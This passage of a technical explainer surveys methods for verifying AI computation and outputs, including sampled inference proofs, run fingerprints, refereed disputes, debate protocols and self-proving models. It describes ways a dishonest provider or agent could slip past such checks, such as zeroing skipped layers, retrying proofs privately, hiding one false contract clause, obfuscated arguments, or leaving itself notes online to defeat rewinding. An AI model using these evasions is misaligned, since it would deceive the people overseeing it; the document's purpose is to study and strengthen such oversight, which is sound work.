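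*FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by a single researcher, applies this to language models. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats and hidden instructions. It generates replies with its ordinary floating-point software, which records the inputs of every matrix product. After each reply, the provider commits to the record, derives a random sample from a hash of it, and proves only the sampled pieces. Each piece must match the exact result computed from its own recorded inputs, within a bound on the rounding error. Rounding differences therefore can't build up from layer to layer, and the provider doesn't need an integer version of the model.

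As with other Fiat–Shamir proofs, a dishonest provider can retry in private. The proposal allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service, and the chance that any of them succeeds must stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. If half the computation is bad, an attempt passes k checks with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the condition is

2⁶⁴ · 2⁻ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰,

which gives k = 104. The proposal reserves half of the permitted error for other failures, such as hash collisions. That leaves 2⁻⁴¹ for sampling and raises k to 105. It draws separately from two pools of computation and one pool of generated tokens, for a total of 315 samples. If the random seed comes from outside, the provider has fewer chances to retry. For 2³⁰ attempts and an error of 2⁻²⁰, 51 samples per pool are enough.

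### What gets through below the threshold

The guarantee begins only where at least half the work in a pool is bad. A provider that skips 49% of the computation in every reply does not violate the formal statement at all. The samples would still catch most cheating on that scale, but they quickly become less effective as the bad share shrinks. With 105 samples from one pool, the formula gives these chances:

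| Bad share of the pool | Chance that one attempt passes | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 × 10⁻³² | 4 × 10³¹ |
| 10% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 64,000 |
| 1% | 35% | 3 |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 1 |

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt in a similar system for GPT-2, a small early language model. At that speed, 64,000 attempts take about 13 minutes.

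Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, so the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. For a single false step in a million, the same condition would require about 73 million checks, so the verifier would do better to check all million steps. Sampling therefore can't protect the engineer against an agent that falsifies one storm simulation.

Sampling works much better against a provider that cheats to save money, because large savings usually require cheating on much of the computation. If the provider sends a request to a cheaper model, every piece of the computation is wrong. When *FlashProve-Next* stored the numbers in all matrix products with fewer bits, 68% of the computation, weighted by cost, failed the check.

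Some shortcuts, however, save much of the computation while few pieces count as bad. A provider can skip half the layers and record zeros as their inputs. The skipped matrix products then pass, because any matrix times zero is zero. In one test this saved 38% of the computation, while only about 0.01% counted as bad. The proposal now also counts a piece as bad if the pieces that feed into it are bad, going back three levels, which makes proofs take roughly ten times as much computation. A provider could still set everything computed for the earlier text to zero above a certain layer. The author estimates that this could save about 70% of the work on the prompt while only 4% counts as bad. The guarantee does not cover this trick, and nobody has measured how much it would harm the replies.

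The system is also not fast yet. A proof with 153 samples for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on one graphics card, whereas Sable proves a full run of a model over 50 times as large in about a fifth of that time. For now, the system's main advantage is that providers can keep their normal software.

### Sampling chunks and paths

Lim and Yong divide a model's run into chunks and commit to the values at every boundary between them. They then prove a few chunks completely. For Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, they proved five of 163 chunks. These were the first and last, which connect the run to the prompt and the answer, and three chosen at random from the rest. Proving them took 21 minutes. The verifier took 46 seconds and didn't need a copy of the weights.

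A single bad chunk in the middle has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of being sampled. If the provider cheats in the same way on every request, 37 audits have a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 audits have a 95% chance. A client who cares about one particular answer gets only one audit. Unlike a PCP, the record has no encoding that would make a single error easier to find.

To stop private retries, Lim and Yong want an independent service to record exactly one commitment per request before anyone knows the random challenge. If the provider could register several commitments and choose among them later, it would regain the advantage of retrying.

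Sampling in two stages can also miss an error because the verifier doesn't open the layer that contains it. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), the verifier picks some layers and then k values within each. If it picks a given layer with probability p and a fraction ρ of that layer's values is wrong, it catches the error with probability p · (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ). With p = 10% and ρ = 1%, checking 300 values gives a 9.5% chance of catching the error. Checking more values in the same layer can't raise this above 10%, so the verifier has to open more layers to do better.

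Opening recorded values without any further proof takes even less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to the run with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a number at random from the model's output and asks for all the numbers and weights that produced it. It recomputes the output number, picks one of its inputs at random, and repeats the process back to the prompt. Single random checks worked less well in the paper's experiments because the differences between two models typically appeared only in the later layers.

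The provider's proving time falls from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the paths exposed every substitute model whose behaviour clearly differed from the original's. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge records that would pass, for example by adjusting the intermediate values step by step towards a false output, but all their attempts failed.

These results don't rule out better forgeries. If the provider alters one number in a layer of width N and computes everything after it correctly, a verifier checking one random path detects the alteration with probability at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, the verifier would need about 2,800 paths to have an even chance of detecting it. Security against arbitrary forgeries remains an open problem for language models. The opened values also reveal parts of the model.

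### Fingerprints of a run

A verifier who has the model can rerun it on the same text, but can't expect an exact match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and produced 80 different replies because the order of floating-point additions varied between runs. A cryptographic hash of the intermediate values would therefore be useless.

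*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compares only the largest values, which rounding affects least. Small values often come from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. With three significant digits, for example, 100.4 and 100.3 both round to 100, so their difference becomes 0 instead of 0.1.

In TOPLOC, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer for every 32 tokens. It treats each position as x and each value as y, and sends the coefficients of a polynomial through all 128 points. This avoids sending the positions, which would take up more space than the values. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the whole layer. The verifier reruns the model, finds the largest values itself, and checks that the polynomial gives nearly the same values at those positions.

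The rerun can be up to 100 times faster than generating the reply, because the verifier, like Sable's prover, can process all the tokens in one pass. In tests on three models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues report that, with its fixed threshold, the method misses smaller changes, such as some forms of quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits.

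A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A provider could write the reply itself, run the right model over it, and send a matching fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR closes this gap by fixing the random seed. Many services choose each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier gets the same noise, and over 98% of its tokens match the provider's.

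Where they differ, the method measures the gap. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "safe" and 7.30 for "secure". If the provider chose "secure", the gap is only 0.01, which rounding could explain. A word with a total of 4.1 would leave a gap of 3.21. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on trusted hardware. About 300 tokens are enough to distinguish a model from its 4-bit version almost perfectly. Activation-DiFR, a variant that compares compressed intermediate values, needs only two tokens, but it can't show how the provider chose the tokens.

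Token-DiFR adds no work for the provider and is well suited to finding persistent faults, such as a bug that kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. One altered word in a long report is harder to detect, because it contributes little to the average and may look like an ordinary rounding difference.

Both methods require the model's weights, because the verifier has to recompute the model's internal values or scores. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor with access can do this. Clients who see only the text have much weaker tests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish four models' outputs from those of their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Another statistical test could detect substitution in larger models, but not when the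 provider substituted only 20% of the replies.

Pal and colleagues' method lets a client check a provider's run without the model's weights if encryption hides the prompt from the provider. The client inserts three test tokens at random positions and compares their scores with a list that a trusted party computed in advance. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on the chosen measure, while the closest altered model, which had one extra training step, differed by 471. But a provider that skips only a few tokens will probably miss the test tokens and escape detection. Running a model on encrypted text also takes much more computation than running it normally.

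### Letting two parties find the disputed step

In a method that Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum published in 2013, two parties run the same program, which can help the engineer find a single false step. If the parties report the same result, she accepts it. If not, she acts as referee and looks for the first step on which they disagree.

Each party can supply a hash of the machine's complete state after any step. Suppose the run has eight steps, and the parties agree on the starting state but not on the final one. The referee asks both parties for the hash after step four, then searches the second half if the hashes match and the first half if they differ.

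| State after | Party A's hash | Party B's hash | Remaining dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 7c | 7c | Steps 5 to 8 |
| Step 6 | e1 | 95 | Steps 5 and 6 |
| Step 5 | 3a | 3a | Step 6 |

The referee now runs step 6, starting from the state with hash 3a. If the result has hash e1, party B's claim is false. The hashes can be the roots of Merkle trees over the machine's memory, so the parties need to open only the few entries this step uses.

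Each question halves the search, so searching a run of 2⁴⁰ steps takes 40 rounds. For the million storm simulations, the engineer would ask 62 questions and execute one step on her laptop. The search would find a single changed number, which random checks would almost certainly miss. The two runs would take two million processor-hours, compared with a billion for a proof with an overhead of 1,000.

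The honest party always wins the dispute, even against several dishonest ones, so the engineer needs only one honest party, not a majority. If two dishonest parties report the same false result, there is no dispute, and if they report different false results, she ends up accepting one of them. Two copies of the same agent are therefore a poor choice if both have the same reason to lie.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts the method to neural networks, whose state can take up many gigabytes. Hashing that state takes about 15 seconds for a model with eight billion weights, which is too long to do after every training step. The parties therefore save only a few checkpoints at first. If they disagree, they rerun the disputed stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step. With 20 checkpoints at each level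 of this search, they rerun less than 6% of the training. They send all the hashes for a level at once because this is quicker than the many rounds of questions a binary search would need.

The parties then compare hashes for each operation, such as a matrix product, within the disputed step. The referee reruns only the first operation whose hashes differ, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

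All of this requires honest parties to get identical results. If two graphics cards round differently, the referee will find a disputed operation and reject an honest party's result. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of additions. With RepOps on an A100 graphics card, running a model with one billion weights took 58% longer and training it took 67% longer. On an older card with less memory, the same training took nearly five times as long as normal. The library works only with 32-bit numbers and one graphics card per party, while companies usually train large models on many cards. An integer model like Sable's avoids the rounding problem.

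### Trusting the hardware instead

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and signs a statement about which program it is running. The client checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. Cai and colleagues note that a trusted execution environment slows the model down much less than a cryptographic proof does, but depends on specific hardware. The client must also trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and assume that nobody can extract secrets through side channels such as power use or timing. An attacker who obtains a signing key can produce a valid signature for any result.

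The table compares the methods by what the verifier has to trust or assume.

| Method | Assumptions | Cost | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled proofs (*FlashProve-Next*) | Secure hash functions, valid bounds on rounding error | 450 s for a model with 0.6 billion weights | Bad work above a chosen share of the computation |
| Sampled chunks (Lim and Yong) | Secure commitments, a challenge from outside | 21 minutes for 5 of 163 chunks of Llama-2-70B | One bad chunk in the middle with probability 1.9% per audit |
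| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | The provider uses another model and doesn't forge the record cleverly | Milliseconds for the provider | Models that behave clearly differently |
| Fingerprints and seeded reruns (TOPLOC, DiFR) | The verifier has the model and reliable thresholds | Little or nothing for the provider, one rerun for the verifier | Persistent use of a wrong model or setting |
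| Refereed disputes (Verde) | At least one honest party, identical results on all hardware | Two to ten times the original computation | Any false step that changes the result |
| Trusted hardware | Secure chips, firmware and signing keys | Much less than a proof | A program other than the approved one |

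## Derivations that rest on human judgement or outside data

Suppose the power company has an agent draft a 2,000-clause contract for a new transmission line, and the agent reports that every clause is legally sound. A lawyer who spends ten minutes on each clause would need 333 hours to confirm this, or about two months of full-time work. As with the storm simulations, a spot check would probably miss a single bad clause. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use long contracts as their motivating example in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions.

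The lawyer is an oracle as defined in the first section, a source that a computation can consult but that has no known formula. Theorists write him as a function O that takes a question written in bits and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The web or a laboratory test can also be an oracle. The agent and the engineer can both consult the lawyer, but each question the engineer asks takes ten minutes of his time, so she wants a check that needs very few questions.

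### Where sum-check breaks

Suppose a contract has four clauses, each with a two-bit address. Let f(w) be 1 if the lawyer rejects the clause at address w, and 0 if he accepts it. The agent claims that the four values of f add up to 0, and the sum-check protocol seems suited to checking this. If the verifier's challenges are 2 and 3, then after two rounds it needs the value of the multilinear extension f̃ at the point (2, 3).

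The contract has no clause (2, 3), so the lawyer has nothing to judge. The verifier could work the value out from his real verdicts, since the formula for the extension gives

f̃(2, 3) = 2f(0,0) − 3f(0,1) − 4f(1,0) + 6f(1,1).

But every verdict appears in this sum, so the verifier would have to collect all of them. The agent can't supply the value either, because the verifier relies on this last evaluation to catch a false claim.

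### Proofs that survive an oracle

A result about proofs relativises if it remains true when the prover, the verifier and the computation are all given access to the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because some problems that a computer can solve with moderate memory and a random oracle have no interactive proof. The PCP theorem also fails with a random oracle.

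The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has proposed a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team reasons that the final verifier is a person, who can answer questions, but nobody can describe a person as a circuit, let alone extend that circuit to a finite field. The rule doesn't apply where a program can do the judging, as with the million storm simulations. A result that relativises may still not be useful, because an oracle represents the limits of human judgement but not those of the AI systems involved. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), researchers arrived at debate by looking for proofs that relativise.

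### Two debaters and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing claims while a human judges who is right. They proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can decide every problem in PSPACE. If the question is whether the first player in a board game can force a win, the two systems play the game and the judge looks only at the final position. The result relativises because an oracle can answer questions about that position, which is an ordinary one rather than a point with coordinates from a finite field.

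In a debate about the contract, debater A claims that all 2,000 clauses are sound, debater B names the one it considers faulty, and the lawyer reads only that clause.

In the 2018 version, however, an honest debater may need exponential time to find its best moves. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore developed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest side does little more work than the derivation itself takes and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three steps:

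1. A writes out the whole derivation, including every question to the oracle and its answer.
2. B names a step that it considers wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step. If the step is a human judgement, it asks the human.

For a derivation of T steps with questions of length l, the debaters' work grows as T log T and the verifier's as l log T. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The protocol allows cross-examination, in which the participants can question independent copies of each debater. If the debater is a language model, deleting the earlier messages from its context produces such a copy. Without cross-examination, the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step by repeated halving, much as in the refereed disputes of the last section, and the verifier's work also grows with the size of the computation's memory.

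A human answers questions only during training, when the debaters learn to predict the human's verdicts. Once the system is in use, it accepts A's output unless B objects, and nobody asks a human. A power company that used it this way would be relying on what B learned in training.

### When people disagree

Human judges often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol for an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. In their example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a study has such a flaw is a matter of judgement. Each judgement takes one round:

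1. A states the probability that a human would call the study flawed, for example 0.75.
2. A and B produce a random number together. Each asks a fresh copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop the whole part. For example, 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. The result is uniformly random if at least one of the two numbers is.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, A records the study as flawed.
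4. B can let this stand or stop the debate. If B stops it, the verifier puts the question to human raters many times, and A loses if the share who say yes is too far from 0.75.

If B never stops the debate, the verifier accepts the final result.

Many small errors in A's probabilities could add up to a wrong conclusion even if each is too small for the raters to notice. The theorem therefore has a stability condition. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than K·δ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements needed grows as K².

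The contract has a large K. If a randomly chosen lawyer accepts each clause with probability 99.95%, independently of the others, all 2,000 clauses pass with probability 37%. At 99.9% per clause, that probability drops to 14%. A change of 0.05 percentage points per clause changes the result by 23 points, so K is at least 460 and K² is over 200,000, far more than the 2,000 verdicts the protocol was supposed to save. In general, the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

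With the published constants, the protocol needs many samples even when K is small. For K = 1, the verifier must detect a gap of 1/600 between the claimed and the true probability, which takes about 20 million samples under the protocol. The theorem guarantees that an honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise this probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised the theorem in Lean, with different constants. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of samples grows with K, but anyone who wanted to run such a debate would have to use a much coarser test.

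### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate works only if one debater argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues add that both debaters must be equally capable and have an incentive to debate properly, and they doubt that these conditions are realistic. The 2018 proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and people must in principle be able to check the derivation by reading all of it.

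In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a case in which lying is easier, and called it an obfuscated argument. A splits a false claim into smaller claims, only one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose A claims that RSA-250, the 250-digit number from the second section, is prime. It argues that no number from 2 up to the square root of RSA-250 divides it, splits this range into ten parts, and claims that none of them contains a divisor. A standard test tells B almost at once that RSA-250 isn't prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. But B can't tell which one without finding out where the smaller factor lies, and finding the factors took 2,700 core-years. B can guess, but it loses if it attacks a true claim. Even if it guesses right, A splits that part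 into ten again, and reaching a single number takes about 125 rounds.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring A to write out every step, which A can't do here because the full argument has more than 10¹²³ divisions. But the requirement also excludes any honest argument that is too long to write out, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can cover them.

In prover-estimator debate, B gives a probability for each of the smaller claims instead of having to find the false one. A must then pick a claim where it thinks B's estimate is wrong, and they debate that claim further. For RSA-250, B can give each of the ten parts a probability of 90%. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so it has no estimate to attack. Ten claims at 90% each don't support a conclusion that needs all ten to be true, so A's argument fails.

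The same would happen to an honest A who used this argument for a real prime. The guarantee therefore covers only conclusions that small errors in B's estimates can't overturn, such as conclusions that rest on several independent pieces of evidence. Independence is hard to establish, since ten reports may all go back to the same faulty measurement. AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists further gaps. B needs more computing power than A by a certain factor, and the existing proof that a good enough B exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. AISI also expects most real tasks to include at least one unstable step. For example, if the agent misunderstands the question at the start, no later step can repair the mistake. The theorems assume that everyone knows which steps are unstable, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

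### What a single prover can't do

If the engineer trusts neither debater, she might prefer a protocol with a single prover she doesn't have to trust, but no such protocol can work for every computation. Suppose the lawyer would reject only clause 812 of the contract's 2,000 clauses, and the agent claims that he accepts them all. The agent runs the honest prover's program but feeds it a false "yes" for clause 812. Its messages are then exactly what an honest prover would send if the lawyer accepted every clause, and the verifier would have to accept those. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the lawyer about clause 812. Since the flaw could be in any clause, the verifier has to ask about two thirds of the clauses to catch it two times out of three.

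Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved a general result of this kind in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle answers each question at random but always gives the same answer to the same question. No succinct argument can verify all computations that query such an oracle, even if the two parties interact and the prover's computing power is limited. A real lawyer's verdicts are not random, and his opinion of one clause may help predict his opinion of a similar one. A protocol might exploit such patterns, but somebody would first have to describe them precisely enough for a proof.

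### One prover is enough if the result is robust

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by considering only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The agent then gains nothing by changing the verdict on one clause. To reach a false output, it has to falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, and random checks easily find one of them.

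The simplest version of their protocol applies when no question depends on an earlier answer:

1. The agent runs the computation and keeps a list of all its questions and the answers. With the answers taken from this list, the computation becomes an ordinary circuit without an oracle.
2. The two parties run an interactive proof of proximity. Its verifier reads only a few entries of a long list and rejects with high probability if the list is far from every valid one. A list is valid here if it leads to the claimed result. If the claim is false, robustness guarantees that the true list is far from every valid one.
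3. The verifier doesn't have the list, so it asks the agent for the entries it needs. It puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.
4. An ordinary interactive proof shows that these are the questions the computation would really have asked.

Often a question depends on earlier answers. If the lawyer considers clause 14 enforceable, for example, the agent may need to ask whether clause 15 conflicts with it. The last step then fails, because working out the questions requires the oracle. The protocol therefore sorts the questions into levels, so that each depends only on answers from earlier levels. Starting with the last level, it uses another proof of proximity to check that the questions follow from the earlier answers. It repeats this check for each earlier level back to the first, where the questions depend only on the input.

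A proof of proximity shows only that some list close to the true one fits. Several such lists may fit, and the agent could switch between them from one level to the next. To prevent this, the agent first sends a checksum of each level, a short value that is different for any two lists close to the true one. If the agent may change at most one entry, the sum of the entries and the sum of each entry times its position are enough. For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, these sums are 3 and 8.

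| Changed entry | Sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 |
| First | 2 | 7 |
| Second | 4 | 10 |
| Third | 2 | 5 |
| Fourth | 2 | 4 |

No two rows match, so the checksum determines the list. This works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the checksum needs two numbers for each change it must allow for. With a million answers and ε = 1%, it needs 20,000 numbers.

If computational soundness is enough, the agent can commit to the list with a Merkle tree instead. It then uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows a list that matches the commitment and leads to the claimed result. The verifier asks the agent to open randomly chosen entries and puts those questions to the oracle.

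Chen and colleagues have a fourth protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, such as the multilinear extension of a database. The agent commits to a polynomial G that encodes its questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point u, has the agent open both polynomials there, and queries the oracle O once to check that O(G(u)) = F(u). A single false answer changes F at almost every point, so the result doesn't have to be robust. But whoever runs the database must be willing to answer questions about points that match none of its entries, which a human judge couldn't do.

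In the table below, n is the length of the input, ℓ the number of questions in the computation, D the depth of the circuit and d the number of levels. The table omits logarithmic factors and the factor needed to lower the soundness error.

| Condition | Questions may depend on earlier answers | Soundness | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Verifier time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust result | No | Statistical | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
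| ε-robust result | Yes | Statistical | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| ε-robust result | Yes | Computational | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Yes | Computational | 1 | n | Logarithmic |

### A million judgements

Suppose the agent reads a million customer comments on a new tariff and reports that most support it. Whether a comment is supportive is a matter of human judgement. If the result is 1%-robust, a false report requires more than 10,000 false entries. The chance that k random checks miss all of them is below 0.99ᵏ. So 110 checks catch a false report two times out of three, 459 catch it 99% of the time, and 2,750 have less than a one in a trillion chance of missing it. At one minute per comment, a person can do 459 checks in less than eight hours. Checking all million would take about eight years of full-time work.

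The engineer could also ignore the agent and take an ordinary poll of the comments. To distinguish 51% support from 50% with a 1% chance of error either way, she would have to read about 54,000 comments. The agent's list helps because she only has to look for wrong entries, and finding one is enough to reject the report.

But she doesn't know beforehand whether the vote was close. If the true support is 49.99%, the agent needs to falsify only about a hundred entries to produce a majority, and 459 checks would probably miss them. She can deal with this by requiring the agent to prove that over 51% of the comments are supportive, and concluding only that more than half are. A false conclusion then again requires more than 10,000 false entries.

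The protocols also assume that the honest prover knows the oracle's answers exactly. An agent that predicts human verdicts will sometimes be wrong. If it misjudges one comment in a thousand, it has a 37% chance of failing at least one of 459 checks, even though its report is correct. A practical version would have to tolerate a few mismatches, and would need more checks to do so safely.

### Rewinding the prover

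*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more efficient protocol for robust computations. It relies on rewinding, which is possible with software but not with people. The verifier saves a snapshot of the AI system after it has fixed its proof, asks for one entry, restores the snapshot, and asks for the next. Because the system never learns what else the verifier asked, it can't adapt its answers. Questioning a second copy, as in the section on PCPs, serves the same purpose but, unlike rewinding, lowers the guaranteed chance of rejecting a false claim.

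The protocol needs no cryptography and has statistical soundness. After reading the circuit once, the verifier runs in time roughly proportional to n + 1/ε plus the length of the output, and queries the oracle on the order of 1/ε times. The prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a classifier that uses only six pixels of an image and identifies the right digit 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on between 256 and 67 million different six-pixel views of one image and checked whether more than half of the answers agreed with a proposed digit. At every size, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 questions for a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. At the largest size, verification took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, and proving took about 60 times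 as long. Both figures would improve with a slower oracle, since the test only looked up stored answers. However, the test favoured the method because Guan and colleagues selected images for which the vote was not close. The typical result would have stayed the same even if 30% of the answers had been changed.

The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, an agent with internet access could leave itself a message online. The engineer must therefore control the machine the agent runs on, which she doesn't if she rents the agent from a provider.

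### Which results are robust

Robust results include majority votes, averages, rankings with clear gaps, and conclusions that rest on many separate observations, if no small group of them is decisive. Chen and colleagues argue that results based on human judgement should be robust, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse has little value. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

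Redundancy doesn't help with the contract, however. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 2,000 clauses, giving 10,000 verdicts in total. Three false verdicts, or 0.03% of the total, are enough to pass a bad clause. The result is robust only for ε up to 0.02%, which makes 1/ε at least 5,000, more than the number of clauses. Adding more lawyers never raises ε above 1 in 4,000. Asking several lawyers protects against one lawyer's slip, but an agent can still hide a bad clause by putting all its false entries there.

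The same is true of any claim that nothing is wrong anywhere, such as a safety case in which every component must hold or a claim that a program has no exploitable bugs. A debater that points out the fault is far more efficient than random checks, provided that it is honest and able to find the fault. Sometimes people can instead change the task so that the whole depends less on each part. For example, many contracts state that if one clause is void, the others remain in force, though a badly worded price clause would still be expensive.

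### Signed answers

Another solution for the contract is to have the oracle sign each answer together with the question (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*). This doesn't require an honest opponent or a robust result. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so the agent can prove in a single short argument that it has a valid signed "yes" for every clause. At the 300,000 cycles per signature mentioned earlier, checking 2,000 signatures takes 600 million cycles, which a zkVM that proves a million cycles per second can prove in ten minutes.

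The lawyer still has to read all 2,000 clauses. Signatures save the bank, the regulator and everyone else from having to ask him again, but they don't reduce the amount of human judgement the result requires. They are therefore better suited to databases and laboratory instruments, which can sign millions of answers, than to training an AI system on the opinions of a few experts.

Signatures also let a prover keep data secret. Suppose a company claims that a secret drug molecule passes certain laboratory tests. A verifier who orders one of the tests has to reveal the molecule's structure. Chiesa and colleagues prove that with an unsigned random oracle, some claims have no proof that hides the secret data, even if the verifier may work for as long as the computation itself. Adding a second debater doesn't change this. With signed results, the company can give a zero-knowledge proof that the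 laboratory approved the molecule. The laboratory still sees the molecule, and anyone who steals its signing key can certify anything.

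## Training models to give answers that can be checked

A proof that a particular language model produced an answer doesn't show that the answer is right. If the answer can be checked quickly, the engineer doesn't need to know how the model found it. She can require the model to prove to a verifier that each answer is correct, and its developers can train it to do so. For example, an agent that plans the output of the company's generators could learn to supply the linear-programming multipliers that prove each plan optimal.

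### Self-proving models

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it answers a question and then proves the answer to a fixed verifier V, in one or more rounds. People write V for one kind of question and prove that it is complete and sound. The model's verifiability is

β = Pr[V accepts the model's answer],

where the probability covers the choice of question from a given distribution as well as the random choices of the model and V.

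Verifiability is therefore an average, while V's soundness error s applies to every question and every prover, even one that knows V's code. A model with β = 96% may fail to prove its answer to the question that matters most to the engineer, but she will know because V rejects. If a model only scores 96% on a test, she gets no warning when an answer is wrong. High verifiability also implies high accuracy, since a model with verifiability β answers at least a share β − s of the questions correctly.

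The experiment in the paper uses greatest common divisors. Suppose the model claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. As proof, it supplies the integers 1 and −1, known as Bézout coefficients. V checks that

212 · 1 + 159 · (−1) = 53

and that 53 divides both numbers, which it does (212 = 4 · 53 and 159 = 3 · 53). Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 53 and can't be larger.

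No false claim has a proof that V accepts, so the soundness error is zero. For example, V rejects 51 because it doesn't divide 212. V also rejects 1, which divides both numbers, because the left-hand side is a multiple of 53 whichever integers the model supplies, so it can't equal 1.

### Learning from transcripts and from verdicts

In transcript learning, developers collect conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier V, and train the model to reproduce the prover's side. This requires an honest prover that is practical to run, such as that of a doubly-efficient protocol. For common divisors, Euclid's algorithm is enough. Sometimes developers can also work backwards from a proof to a question. For example, to get a prime p along with the factors of p − 1, which help certify that p is prime, they can multiply 2 · 3 · 7 to get 42, add 1, and test whether 43 is prime. If they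 started from a large p instead, factoring p − 1 might be infeasible. However, a model trained on examples built backwards may learn patterns specific to their construction instead of a general method.

Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback needs no transcripts. The model answers a question and replies to V. If V accepts, training makes everything the model wrote in that conversation more likely; otherwise nothing changes. The model can find proofs that no transcript contained. For instance, 212 · 4 + 159 · (−5) is also 53, and V accepts that proof too. But the model must already succeed sometimes. With a verifiability of one in a million, a batch of 2,048 questions would almost never produce an accepted proof, so Amit and colleagues start with transcripts and switch to feedback later.

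They trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million weights, on numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct answers | Proved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Finding the coefficients is harder than finding the divisor. The greatest common divisor of 46 and 39 is 1, but the proof consists of the coefficients −11 and 13, and a single wrong digit makes it invalid. After training on transcripts alone, the model got only 1.2% of its answers wrong but failed to prove 39.7% of them. About 97% of the answers that V rejected were therefore correct. An accepted answer is certain to be correct, but when V rejects one, the engineer has to ask again or find another model, even though the answer was probably correct.

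The most successful method adds steps of Euclid's algorithm before the coefficients. The model also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than its training examples showed, so it wasn't just copying those steps. Runs of this kind took about 75 minutes each on one graphics card. The run with verifier feedback took more than a month, and its benefit is less clear because the gain in the paper's text, from 40% to 79.3%, differs from the one in the table.

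### Exact verifiers for larger models

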